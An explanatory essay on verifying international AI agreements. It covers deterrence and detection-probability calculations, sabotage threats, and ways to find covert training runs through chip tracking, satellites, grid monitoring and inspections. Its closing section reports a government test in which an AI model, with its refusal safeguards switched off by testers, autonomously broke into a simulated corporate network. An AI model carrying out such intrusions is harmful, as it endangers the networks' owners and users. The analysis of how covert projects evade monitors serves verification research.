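*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is more hopeful about copying the IAEA. It notes that the agency's first safeguards, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that the agency gradually extended them until they became intrusive and widely respected. An AI inspectorate could start small in the same way. But the IAEA had been inspecting NPT members for about 20 years before the discoveries in Iraq made it look seriously for undeclared sites, and a compute threshold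 may not stay useful for even 10 years.

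## How does the required detection probability depend on the stakes?

Verification can deter a rival from cheating, and it can reveal a violation early enough to limit the damage. The two purposes may require very different detection probabilities, even for the same violation. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative, not estimates of how likely monitors are to find a real project.

### When does cheating not pay?

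Suppose a government compares cheating with keeping the agreement. Let G be what it gains if nobody detects the violation in time, P the penalty it suffers if monitors do, and d the probability that they do. Compared with complying, cheating is worth on average

(1 − d)G − dP

Cheating does not pay when this is below zero, which means

d > G/(G + P)

| Gain, G | Penalty, P | Detection probability must exceed |
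|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 99 | 396 | 20% |

If the prize for cheating is 99 and the penalty for being caught is 1, detection has to be nearly certain to deter a violation. With the same prize and a penalty of 396, a 20 per cent chance of detection is enough. The required probability depends only on the ratio of prize to penalty, so a huge prize requires near-certain detection only if nobody can impose a comparably large penalty. If detection comes late, there may be no penalty at all, because a violator that already has a decisive advantage can ignore complaints and resist sanctions.

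A violator may also bring part of the penalty on itself. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to pause their AI development, though either might secretly continue. If one catches the other in time, it restarts its own programme, and both end up in an open race. Gan assumes a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Each country values survival at 1 and sole control of advanced AI at 4, and expects to get half of that control unless one side gets ahead. After costs, pausing is worth 2.5 to each country, cheating undetected is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1.0. The gain from undetected cheating (G) is therefore 0.7 and the loss from being caught (P) is 1.5, so a 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating.

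Gan has no evidence for the values of survival and control, and the required detection probability depends on them. If the prize of control is worth 40 instead of 4, the same formulas require a detection probability of 66 per cent. With the other assumptions unchanged, the requirement never passes 70 per cent, however large the prize, because the race that follows detection might destroy the prize. But governments that doubt the dangers of AI are much harder to deter. If both governments think the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent whatever they do, a prize of 40 requires a detection probability of 97 per cent.

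The terms of an agreement can reduce the gain from cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests looking for the kind of agreement that least increases the first defector's chance of winning the race. An agreement to declare large training runs gives a violator less of an advantage than a pause would, because rivals keep improving their models while the violator hides its training runs.

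Inspections can reduce the gain too, even if they never catch anyone. In *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, a 1989 report from the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, Lippitz and Strait expected the Soviet Union to do whatever it could to stop inspectors from finding a violation. But a violator that has to prepare for sudden inspections must spend more on hiding, for example by scattering its factories. Suppose hiding costs 5, whether or not it works. A violator with G = 9 and P = 1 then has a net gain of 4 and a net penalty of 6, and the required detection probability falls from 90 to 40 per cent.

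Lippitz and Strait also allow for false accusations. A country that might be penalised even if it complies has less reason to comply. With G = 1 and P = 4, a 10 per cent chance of being falsely accused and penalised makes complying worth −0.4 on average, which raises the required detection probability from 20 to 28 per cent. A 30 per cent chance raises it to 44 per cent. Monitors who make accusations on weak evidence, such as an unexplained electricity bill, will catch more violations, but they may also weaken the incentive to comply.

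### How much risk will the other side accept?

A government may cheat even when it has more to lose than to gain, perhaps because it overestimates its ability to hide the violation. The other side therefore has to consider how badly it could suffer if deterrence failed.

Let c be the probability that the rival cheats, p the probability that an undetected violation proves decisive, and L the loss if it does. If R is the largest average loss the government will tolerate, it needs c(1 − d)pL to be no more than R. That gives

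d ≥ 1 − R/(cpL)

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the rival cheats, L is 1, and R is 0.01. The government then accepts a 1 per cent chance of a decisive defeat.

| Chance that an undetected violation is decisive, p | Required detection probability |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% | None |

Much of the disagreement between supporters of strict and tolerant standards is about p. If p is 5 per cent, the overall risk is already 1 per cent without any monitoring. The earlier calculation, which gave each of the five premises a 70 per cent chance of being true, put p at about 17 per cent. On these assumptions, keeping the risk to 1 per cent would require a detection probability of about 70 per cent.

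Better monitoring can also reduce c. If a credible threat of discovery cut the chance of cheating from 20 to 2 per cent, the government would meet its 1 per cent limit even with p at 50 per cent and no chance of detecting the cheating that remained. Monitoring would still be necessary, because without it the chance of cheating would rise again. But a modest detection probability can be reassuring if a government is confident that it deters cheating, although the government cannot directly observe the other side's G and P.

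*Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) gives an example from a treaty that bans nuclear weapons in orbit, in which inspectors check a tenth of the satellites and recognise a warhead 90 per cent of the time. If they find none, they can be only 43 per cent sure that a country has no more than five warheads in orbit. But a country that has put five there faces a 37 per cent chance of discovery. By the deterrence formula, that is enough to deter it if it would lose at least 1.7 times as much from discovery as it hoped to gain from the warheads.

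Gan's example has the same gap. A 32 per cent detection probability makes cheating unprofitable, but a country that cheats anyway still succeeds 68 per cent of the time. In the first year of the pause, this is equivalent to about a 3 per cent chance of discovery each month. Monitors would need a monthly chance of about 17 per cent to reduce the violator's chance of success to 10 per cent. Yet monitoring is so expensive that neither country would pay for a monthly chance above about 5 per cent, which would catch just under half of violations within the year.

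Both conditions treat each government as a single decision-maker that weighs average gains and losses, although some leaders are reckless and others fear even a small chance of disaster. They ignore that a violator acts on the detection probability it believes in, which may be far from the true one. They also cover only a single attempt, although a government whose project failed could try again, and neither compares the agreement with having none. Nobody can measure the inputs for AI with any precision, so the results are more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for setting a required detection probability in a treaty.

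### Finding the project before the deadline

In both conditions, d is the probability of detection that leaves time to respond. With the earlier 10 per cent monthly chance of discovery, the cumulative chance is 47 per cent after six months, and it reaches 90 per cent after 22 months and 99 per cent after 44 months.

Suppose a covert run lasts nine months, and the model is dangerous as soon as training ends. Monitors have a 61 per cent chance of discovering the run before it finishes. But if other governments need three months to confirm the finding, agree on a response and carry it out, monitors must discover the run within the first six months, and the chance of that is 47 per cent. Governments could raise the chance of stopping the run in time, without any new sensors, by agreeing on their response in advance.

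Faster AI progress would leave monitors less time to find a project. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding it within a year, they need a monthly chance of about 17 per cent. To have the same chance within three months, they need a monthly chance of about 54 per cent.

The time available to detect cheating also shrinks during a long pause. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips while they pause, so a country that decides to cheat later can train faster. At the start, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with its paused rival. Two years later it needs less than six. Monitoring that gave a 32 per cent chance of timely detection at the start would by then give only 17 per cent. The countries could pay for more monitoring, but after about 19 months the amount needed to deter cheating would cost more than the pause was worth to them. If monitoring cost half as much,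 they could continue the pause for nearly 32 months. An agreement that also limited the supply of new chips would slow this process.

### Several methods and the least watched route

Monitors can combine methods. If three independent methods each have a 60 per cent chance of detecting a project, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4³, or about 6 per cent, so together they have about a 94 per cent chance of detecting it.

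Methods that share a weakness catch fewer violators together than independent methods would. Suppose one violator in five knows a trick that defeats all three methods, and each method catches 75 per cent of the others. Each method alone catches 60 per cent of all violators, but the three together catch only 79 per cent. If all three always succeeded or failed together, using three would be no better than using one.

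Mauricio Baker and four colleagues describe six largely independent verification methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. If the six methods were fully independent and each had a 60 per cent chance of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one would detect it would be 99.6 per cent. But many of the technical tools have not been built or thoroughly tested, and Baker and his colleagues expect that violators could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. The human methods are available sooner, but whistleblowing and interviews could both fail if a project employed only people willing to keep quiet and lie.

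A violator will also look for the route where monitors are least likely to catch it. Suppose monitors have a 94 per cent chance of detecting illegal training at a declared data centre, 70 per cent if the violator splits the work among several cloud companies, and 40 per cent if it builds a hidden site. A violator that knows this will build the hidden site, so the overall chance of detection is 40 per cent, and raising the 94 per cent to 99 would not change it. With G = 9 and P = 1, the hidden site is worth 5 on average (0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 1), so the violator would use it unless building and hiding it cost more than 5.

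Unpredictable inspections make it harder for a violator to find the route least likely to be detected. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) belongs to a branch of game theory that studies how inspectors with limited resources should act against people who have a reason to cheat. In a simple case, an inspector can visit only one of two sites. If the violator knows which one, it will use the other and always escape detection. If the inspector chooses by tossing a coin, the violator has a 50 per cent chance of being discovered at either site.

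### After detection, what?

The deterrence formula assumes that a detected violator will be penalized, but somebody has to impose the penalty. The strategist Fred Iklé considered how in a RAND study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), and in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?" He argued that a country would not fear detection if it thought it could discourage, get around or absorb the response.

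*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts 2001) reports that Iklé called a response restorative if it only returned the military situation to its state before the agreement. He doubted that such a response would deter cheating, because the violator could reason "heads you lose, tails we're even". If the violator got nothing out of the agreement, P is zero, and no detection probability below certainty will make cheating unattractive. A restorative response is enough in Gan's example only because both countries value the pause and would lose it. A country that had joined an AI agreement reluctantly, or as cover, would lose little if it ended.

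A stronger response would deter better, but the injured country would have to spend more on defence and risk a more intense arms race. Iklé thought the country might prefer to protect other policies that seemed more promising. He expected economic and political sanctions to restrain cautious governments more than adventurous ones, and he had little faith in world opinion because "memory is so short".

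According to Roberts, treaties had many ways of handling violations by 2001, from standing commissions to referral to the UN Security Council. But the United States often had trouble convincing its allies that a violation had happened. In the 1980s, for example, it failed to persuade many of them that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. A government that learned of a covert training run from a secret source might have the same trouble, and could lose months arguing about the evidence.

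Countries also tend to leave enforcement to those a violation threatens. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern members of the NPT showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members showed little interest in Iraq's. A coalition against an AI violator might be easier to form, since a decisive advantage would threaten nearly every country.

*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, from the National Institute for Public Policy, looks for an answer to Iklé's question in four cases: the limits on Germany after the First World War, the Krasnoyarsk radar, Iraq and North Korea. Whether enforcement succeeds can depend on the violator's position. Gorbachev wanted START, and Iraq had lost a war. A great power that expected its next AI model to put it permanently ahead would be in neither position.

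### Sabotage as the penalty

Rivals might instead threaten to sabotage the project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose this in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect any state that bids for AI dominance to face sabotage, from covert interference with training to cyber attacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centres. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The threat should grow with the stakes, because rivals have more reason to attack a project the closer it seems to giving its owner control over them.

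Iskander Rehman and two RAND colleagues objected that a country that halts its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If so, P is close to zero and Iklé's problem returns. Hendrycks and Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that threats would be useful even against a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow its research, and refusing to negotiate would make its intentions clear. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb, and want MAIM to lead to negotiated inspections.

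MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. Stuxnet, a computer worm designed to destroy Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached, and an AI developer whose training run was corrupted could restart from an earlier copy. Suppose monitors have a 90 per cent chance of finding a project, and sabotage then stops it half the time. The violator would succeed 55 per cent of the time. If the prize is 9, its rivals would have to inflict harm worth at least 5.5 whenever they found a project in order to deter it. Destroying the project might not do that much harm, in which case they would have to threaten other targets as well, increasing the danger of war.

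The threat might also be hard to believe. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if developers learned to protect their projects from covert sabotage and cyber attacks, only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

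False alarms would be far more dangerous if countries answered suspected violations with sabotage than they are in an ordinary treaty dispute. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is racing ahead and order sabotage, when China is only preparing a national cloud service. Suppose monitors catch 90 per cent of violators but raise an alarm about 10 per cent of countries that comply. If the chance that a country is cheating is 20 per cent, about 31 per cent of alarms are false. If deterrence works and that chance falls to 5 per cent, about 68 per cent are false, so an attack ordered in response to an alarm becomes more likely to hit an innocent country.

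Hendrycks and Khoja answer that AI races would create these dangers with or without MAIM, and that better communication and verification would reduce them. That is a good argument for verification, but it also means that sabotage cannot replace it. A threat of sabotage might let a treaty deter violations with a lower chance of detecting them, but a government needs much stronger evidence to bomb a data centre than to lodge a complaint.

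Mazarr would rather reduce what a violator could gain. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, keep up with each other's progress, and make their computer networks, infrastructure and AI industries harder to disable. Frelinger and Mueller also favour resilience over an all-out race. In the reassurance formula, such defences lower p, the chance that an undetected violation proves decisive. Cutting p from 20 to 10 per cent would lower the required detection probability from 75 to 50 per cent. The defences would also make cheating less tempting, provided the rival could see that they worked.

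## How likely is a hidden AI project to be found before it succeeds?

The examples so far have required detection probabilities from 20 to 99 per cent. Monitors could probably detect a covert project with 100,000 chips in one place with a probability near the top of that range, but not one with a few hundred. Nobody can measure these probabilities directly because there is no known covert project, so researchers have worked out what one would need and what traces it would leave.

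### What a covert project needs

The smaller cluster from the earlier examples, with 10,000 chips, would need about 289 days to reach a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. At the prices Scher gives, the chips alone would cost $250 million to $375 million, and buying that many without leaving records would be hard. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and that only three companies make the fast memory they need.

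The cluster would draw about 16 megawatts including cooling, as much as 13,000 American homes, based on the figures in Parshall's *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026). Parshall also estimates that every 16 chips need about one hands-on repair a year, so technicians would make more than 600 a year. Any of these technicians could reveal the project, as could the electricians who wired the building and the researchers who designed the model.

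Construction takes time too, and monitors may have their best chance of finding a project then. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines clusters hidden underwater. Few companies make the pressure vessels such a cluster would need, and other ships can track the ships that lay its power cables. The paper concludes that hiding a cluster there would be much harder than the alternatives, partly because large training runs need so much maintenance.

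### Checking declared data centres

Like nuclear inspectors, monitors would have to check that declarations are both correct and complete. Undeclared work might take place inside a known data centre or at a hidden site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and his colleagues, proposes six layers of verification meant to cover all of this.

| Layer | How it would work | What exists today | Main weakness |
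|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep records of what they run, for confidential analysis | Some versions are common, but not secure enough for rival states | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Mostly designs | The strongest versions need new hardware |
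| Sensors | Power readings show how much computing a site did, and trusted computers rerun samples of the declared work | Needs sensors, secure enclosures and trusted computers | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations confidentially | Could start soon | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start soon | Staff may lie successfully |
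| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and cyber operations | In use | Hard for other countries to check |

The sensor layer lets inspectors check a data centre's declared jobs against its measured activity. Suppose power readings show that a data centre with 100,000 chips was busy for 100 days, but the declared jobs account for only 90. In ten days, the site could complete about a third of a run of 10²⁶ calculations, so inspectors would want an explanation for the missing time.

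Taps and sensors can monitor only the sites where they are installed. They make it harder to divert computing from declared sites, but finding a hidden site depends mostly on informants, interviews and intelligence. Baker and his colleagues say it is unclear how effective these three methods are. They designed their scheme to detect projects that use thousands of chips for several months, not very small ones.

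*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, rated whether several kinds of agreement could be verified, both at the time and after five years of serious effort. With that effort, rules on data-centre computing went from "no" to "yes", and an agreement to detect and respond to AI emergencies went from "no" to "maybe". Rules on AI-enabled weapons went only from "very limited" to "limited".

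These ratings rest on four deliberately pessimistic assumptions: developers can spread training across many sites with little loss of efficiency, better methods rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover that work. If conditions turn out better, verification should be easier. The "yes" still depends on both governments installing special hardware in their data centres and building a jointly verified data centre to analyse the results in confidence. Nor is the "yes" a probability of detection, since a workable system could still miss one violation in ten.

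AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors with access to records, staff and hardware could already make unapproved runs extremely difficult to hide. That seems plausible for laboratories and data centres that inspectors know about, provided a great power would let foreigners work inside them. Present laws require much less. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says they rely on developers reporting on themselves, which does not replace outside verification.

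American and Chinese researchers have at least begun to work on the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, sets out how the two countries might turn general goals for AI into specific claims that each could check. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Some of the methods are more developed than others, and the paper calls for more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry before anyone settles on an arrangement.

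If serious work began in January 2027, Harack's five years would end in late 2031, after the date by which Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field.

### What satellites can see

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the usual methods fail to find hidden sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100 chips, or 10 megawatts of server power. The table combines their description with the chip speed from the earlier examples, on the assumption that nobody is trying to disguise the building.

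| Chips | Power for servers | Time to reach 10²⁶ calculations | What a satellite might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 29 days | Very large cooling equipment |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 289 days | Cooling towers or big chillers on a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 8 years | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 79 years | Ordinary air conditioning |

Cooling is the main sign that could reveal a hidden data centre. Ten thousand chips fit in about 2,000 square metres, and a cooling tower would be unusual on a building that small. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43 per cent of larger buildings. Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite pictures found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

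That is only one study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a violator would try to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal 100,000 chips, but they can't be fully confident of ruling out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic. They think a state could covertly supply hundreds of megawatts to a project spread over several sites, and note that about 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts each.

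Scher and Thiergart add that chips become about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year. If that continues, computing that takes 10 megawatts today would take about 1 megawatt in five years, well below the size Clymer's program could recognise.

### Chips that nobody can trace

For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than look for buildings. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI takes the same approach. It would move chips into monitored facilities, require registration of any cluster with more than about 16 H100s' worth of computing power, and shut down chips when inspectors could not be sure what they were being used for.

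New chips would be easier to track than those already sold, because so few factories make them. If inspectors couldn't track a factory's output, governments could halt its production. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China. Governments could probably trace many of these, but Koopmanschap and Barten still expect about a million to remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 per cent of all the chips, though it excludes smaller sites and uses only public information.

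Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. According to CNAS (2026), an American think tank, Chinese developers use smuggled chips to narrow the gap in computing power. Even an honest government might not know how many smuggled chips its own companies have.

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, is more optimistic. Under its Plan A, published in July 2026, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, using customer records and the visibility of large data centres. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about the plan, put the share of chips in large, declarable data centres at about 99 per cent, and the initial cost of verification hardware at under $10 billion.

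A million missing chips would be about 5 per cent of the total, and the AI Futures Project's 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000. Even the lower figure is about three times the 100,000 or so chips that CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes in leading American training runs. At the speed in the earlier examples, 300,000 chips working together would perform 10²⁶ calculations in less than ten days.

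Yet the AI Futures Project expects a covert project with 1.5 per cent of a country's chips to need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage. The ten-day figure is shorter because it covers only the time needed to break the agreement. The longer estimate depends heavily on how fast the compute needed for training falls. If it fell tenfold a year and the covert project could use the improvements, after two years its 300,000 chips could do what would take 30 million today, more than now exist.

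Plan A also depends on tools that nobody has finished. Friedman says in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the project's own assessment lists core work on inspections and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track, yet the scenario reaches nearly complete accounting in about three years.

### One project at many small sites

Developers normally train a model in one place because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while before combining its changes with those from other sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if such methods keep improving, frontier training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. It is still unclear whether models trained across dispersed sites can keep up with the best models.

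Parshall estimated how hard it would be to find a dispersed project in the United States by monitoring the electricity grid. The study's smallest sites each have 16 chips and use about 26 kilowatts, roughly as much as 20 homes. A site with its own meter would stand out because training runs day and night and most businesses don't. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a comparably steady load.

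Utilities already look for smaller electricity users. Sacramento's utility flagged customers whose use averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts and gave their names to the police. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year at up to 4,000 sites, each using about as much power as one of Parshall's. The utility compared the electricity it sent out with what its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. But that discrepancy came from theft, and a covert AI project that paid its bills would not leave the same one.

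A small site is harder to find on the premises of a business that already uses much more electricity. Parshall counts about 235,000 places in the United States that could hide 16 chips this way. A two-year run of 10²⁶ calculations would need about 131 such sites. The chips in this estimate use less precise arithmetic, so they work about twice as fast as those in the earlier examples. Inspectors making 2,650 random visits a year would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the sites before the run ended.

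If the violator hurried to finish the run in one year, it would need 262 sites, and the same number of inspections a year would still give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But finding a site on the last day would be too late. The chance of finding one by the halfway point is only 78 per cent, and inspectors would have to make twice as many visits to raise it to 95 per cent. They would also have to trace the remaining sites from the first one they found.

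The violator might choose bigger sites, or put small ones inside much larger businesses. The table gives Parshall's central estimates of the visits needed each year when the violator can do this.

| Calculations in the run | 90% chance of discovery | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 33,000 | 40,000 | 53,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 5,400 | 6,700 | 9,800 |
| 10²⁷ | 620 | 800 | 1,200 |

For comparison, the American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year. Once a country has enough inspectors to catch most runs of a given size, near-certain detection takes relatively little extra work. Raising the detection probability from 90 to 99 per cent takes less than twice as many visits, whereas detecting a run one-tenth the size takes five to nine times as many.

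These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a hidden site when they visit it. If they recognised only half of the hidden sites they visited, they would need about twice as many visits. Parshall leaves out sites that generate their own power off the grid. He also discloses that an AI wrote the study's appendices and most of its footnotes.

The biggest assumption is that inspectors can trust the electricity data. That is reasonable when a government is looking for a private company's hidden project on its own territory, but much less so when the government itself is the violator. The United States and China would need to let each other's inspectors choose thousands of businesses to visit each year, whereas in 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a number of yearly inspections between three and seven.

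Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, finds that, besides inspections, the most effective measures include tracking chips, encouraging whistleblowers, and limiting the memory and computing power of unregistered hardware. According to Parshall's results, the memory limit in MIRI's draft treaty would raise the number of 16-chip sites needed for a run of 10²⁷ calculations from 1,300 to about 34,000. For a run of 10²⁶, the number would rise only from 131 to 298.

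MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a combination of methods would make such an operation highly unlikely to stay secret. Parshall's figures support that for a run with hundreds of sites. But MIRI's draft treaty bans runs above 10²⁴ calculations, and two of Parshall's 16-chip sites could probably complete such a run within two years. Inspectors choosing businesses at random would have to visit about 90,000 a year for a 95 per cent chance of finding either site, so MIRI would have to rely almost entirely on chip records and informants.

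### How long did secret nuclear sites stay hidden?

Nuclear history offers a rough check on these estimates. American intelligence believed that Syria began building a reactor at Al Kibar in 2001. Israel bombed it in September 2007, before it started operating. An Iranian opposition group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, and Western leaders announced the discovery of another, at Fordow, in September 2009. Neither plant was yet enriching uranium on a large scale. Iraq did better at hiding its programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the country lost a war.

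Suppose monitors took six years on average to find a hidden AI site, about as long as Syria's reactor lasted, and had the same chance of finding it each day. They would have a 12 per cent chance of finding a 10,000-chip site during its 289-day run. If they could also detect the site during 18 months of construction, the chance would rise to 32 per cent.

This comparison is crude. Public announcements can come years after intelligence agencies learn of a site, and the list leaves out undiscovered sites. Nuclear plants also have distinctive equipment and materials, while a data centre resembles many lawful buildings. But the nuclear cases show why speed matters. Governments could take years to find Natanz or Fordow and still have time to respond, because the plants took years to build and bring into full operation.

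### Which projects could monitors catch?

Monitors are most likely to achieve near-certain detection of a single site with 100,000 chips, if they look for it during construction. The site would draw 100 megawatts and require a very large chip purchase. Once it was running, monitors would have only 29 days to find it before it completed 10²⁶ calculations. A detection probability above 90 per cent seems realistic if governments combine satellite pictures with chip records and intelligence, though no public study has tested that figure against a state determined to hide such a site.

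Confidence should be much lower for a disguised site with 10,000 chips. A site of that size is at the limit of what satellites can recognise, and the world has enough untraced chips to supply many of them. Its long training run would give informants and intelligence agencies more time to expose it, but nobody has good evidence of how often they would succeed. A government that required a 99 per cent chance of finding such a site could not justifiably claim to have met that standard.

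Monitors can detect dispersed projects that are large enough. With trustworthy electricity data and about 10,000 inspections a year, they could have a 99 per cent chance of finding part of a two-year run of 10²⁶ calculations. They would not meet the example standard's 30-day deadline, since 6,700 inspections a year would give only a 12 per cent chance of detection in the first month. But because the run lasts two years, a later discovery could still leave time to respond. For runs of 10²⁵ calculations or fewer, neither satellites nor random inspections offer much assurance.

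Inspections would become less effective as training required less computation. Epoch AI's best guess is that the computation needed to train a given model falls tenfold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ calculations today would take 10²⁵ in two years, and the number of inspections needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding the run would rise from 800 a year to 40,000. Governments that want near-certain detection would therefore do best to count the chips early. If every new chip went to a monitored site from the day the agreement took effect, a violator could use only the chips it had already hidden.

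## If the training was missed, could use of the model be detected?

A trained model gives its owner no advantage until somebody uses it, so monitors who miss the training run have a second chance to discover the project. Their chance of success depends on how the model is used. A country would struggle to hide a new fleet of missiles, but a model running on a few chips may be able to break into a computer network in less than a day.

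### Three stages after training

A violator would probably run many copies of the model to do research, turn the results into weapons or products, and then use them against its rivals. The timings in the table come from the earlier example, in which the research took three months and building a weapon took another six.

| Stage | What might be visible | Who could see it | Time left when the stage begins |
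|---|---|---|---|
| Research by many copies | Computing load, hiring, changes in what scientists publish, unexplained technical advances | Staff, electricity companies, satellites, intelligence agencies | Nine months |
| Making weapons or products | Large purchases, new factories, tests | Suppliers, customers, satellites, intelligence agencies | Six months, or two weeks for software |
| Acting on rivals | Break-ins, stolen secrets, unusual military or commercial success | Mainly the victims | None, unless the gain builds up over many operations |

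Daley mentions several of these traces, and worries that a rival could combine data on power use, hiring, publications and supply chains to work out a laboratory's plans. Monitors could use the same data to look for a covert project.

A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would still draw about 16 megawatts while running copies of the model to do research, so monitors could keep looking for the building. But the copies could run in different places, because they don't have to exchange results constantly as the chips in a training run do. If each copy needs eight chips, the violator could split the cluster among 1,250 sites, each using about as much power as ten homes. It would then have to trust more people, and inspectors would have more sites to find.

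The violator could also run its model in declared data centres, among millions of lawful jobs. Harack and colleagues suggest that the operator record each job in a form it cannot later alter, and that the other side inspect a random sample. If one job in 10,000 were part of a banned research project, checking 30,000 jobs would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only five jobs in a billion were banned, the chance would be about 0.015 per cent.

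Sampling could expose large-scale research, but probably not a single cyber attack. Harack and colleagues think use is generally harder to regulate than development, partly because a small amount of use might be enough to create a biological or cyber weapon. Inspectors also may not recognise a banned job, because a model looking for flaws in software does the same work whether its owner plans to fix or exploit them.

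### Weapons that need factories or laboratories

Rivals would be able to see much more if the violator built missiles, interceptors or satellites. It would have to buy materials, then build, test and deploy the weapons, which would take years for a large force. It could save time by building factories before the model was ready. A country can expand its drone industry, for example, without revealing that it is waiting for a better design.

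Laboratories are harder to interpret. Daley, drawing on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, contrasts missile silos, which are large and stay in one place, with a fermenter, which may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Monitors could photograph a new biological plant without learning what it makes. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for 16 years despite having tens of thousands of staff.

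If the violator wanted economic power, it could sell access to the model, but customers would soon notice how good it was and rivals could distill it. Using the model only inside a few trusted companies would be safer but would limit the profits.

### A break-in for $168

Cyber attacks need neither factories nor much computing power. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on the simulated network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. In the institute's earlier tests, the designers had planted a way in, but this time they did not, and they followed many of the practices real companies use to defend themselves.

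OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, without human help. Its median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The slightly older GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429.

If a chip costs $3 an hour to rent, $168 pays for 56 hours on one chip, or the equivalent of fewer than four chips for 15.4 hours. At the same price, renting 10,000 chips for 289 days would cost about $208 million, enough for 1.2 million such break-ins. Monitors looking for a large computing load could not notice one of them.

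Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the test does not show whether the model could avoid detection, because the network had automated defences but no security team watching it. The network was also smaller than most companies', and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the testers had intended. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the model refuse such work, but that matters less here because a government would hardly put such safeguards on its own covert model.

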